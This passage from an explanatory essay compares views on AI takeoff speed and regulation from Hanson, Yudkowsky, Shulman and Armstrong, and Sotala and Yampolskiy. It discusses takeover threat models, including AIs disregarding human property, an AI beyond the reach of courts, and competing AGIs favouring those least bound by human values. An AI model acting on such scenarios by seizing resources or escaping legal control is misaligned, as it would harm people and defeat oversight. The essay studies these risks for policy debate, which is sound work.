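| Hibbard, 2003 | Gradual, over years or decades | In favor |
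| Robin Hanson | Gradual, with no single AI far ahead | Against special rules for AI |
| Yudkowsky, 2001–2008 | Probably sudden | Against relying on them |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Possibly very fast | Great potential benefits, but hard to enforce |
| Yudkowsky, since 2023 | Possibly sudden | In favor of a worldwide ban |

Robin Hanson, the economist who wanted robots to obey the same laws as people, was Yudkowsky's best-known opponent on takeoff. MIRI (2013) published their debate as a book. Hanson expected a more gradual transition, like the Industrial Revolution, with many AIs developing together across the economy. But he thought the economy might double in months instead of years. If it doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as large after one year, and a legislature would still struggle to keep up.

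Hanson thought that if AIs respected human property, humans might own a small share of an enormously rich world, much as retired people keep their savings even though younger people could band together and take them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with the example of British workhorses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million by 1924 because engines had driven the value of their labor below the cost of their feed. The comparison is imperfect because horses had no savings, but savings would not protect humans from an AI that no court can punish.

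When the White House asked for advice on AI policy in 2025, Hanson told it to do nothing special and rely on ordinary law and liability. He had two proposals he considered better than doing nothing: insurance against robots taking people's jobs, and a liability rule for AIs that "foom". He left them out because he expected politicians to hear only that there was a problem and then make bad rules. He thinks governments do well with services that people use every day and can easily judge, such as water and roads, and badly with things like nuclear energy. This evidence comes long after his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, but it shows that someone can reject a hard takeoff and still oppose regulation because they distrust governments.

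Yudkowsky, by contrast, came to want a ban while he still feared a hard takeoff. His institute, MIRI, changed its position too. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed on the Clearer Thinking podcast whether chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could gain time.

A fast takeoff can even be an argument for a treaty, as it was for Shulman and Armstrong, because each government has more to fear from the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a slow takeoff could leave many AGIs competing, with an advantage for those least burdened by human values. A slow takeoff could also speed up without much warning. If AI does half the work of developing AI and humans do the rest at their old pace, progress can at most double, but if humans do only 1 percent of the work, progress could be up to 100 times as fast as when they did everything. A government that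 waited to see which kind of takeoff it was getting might find out too late to respond.
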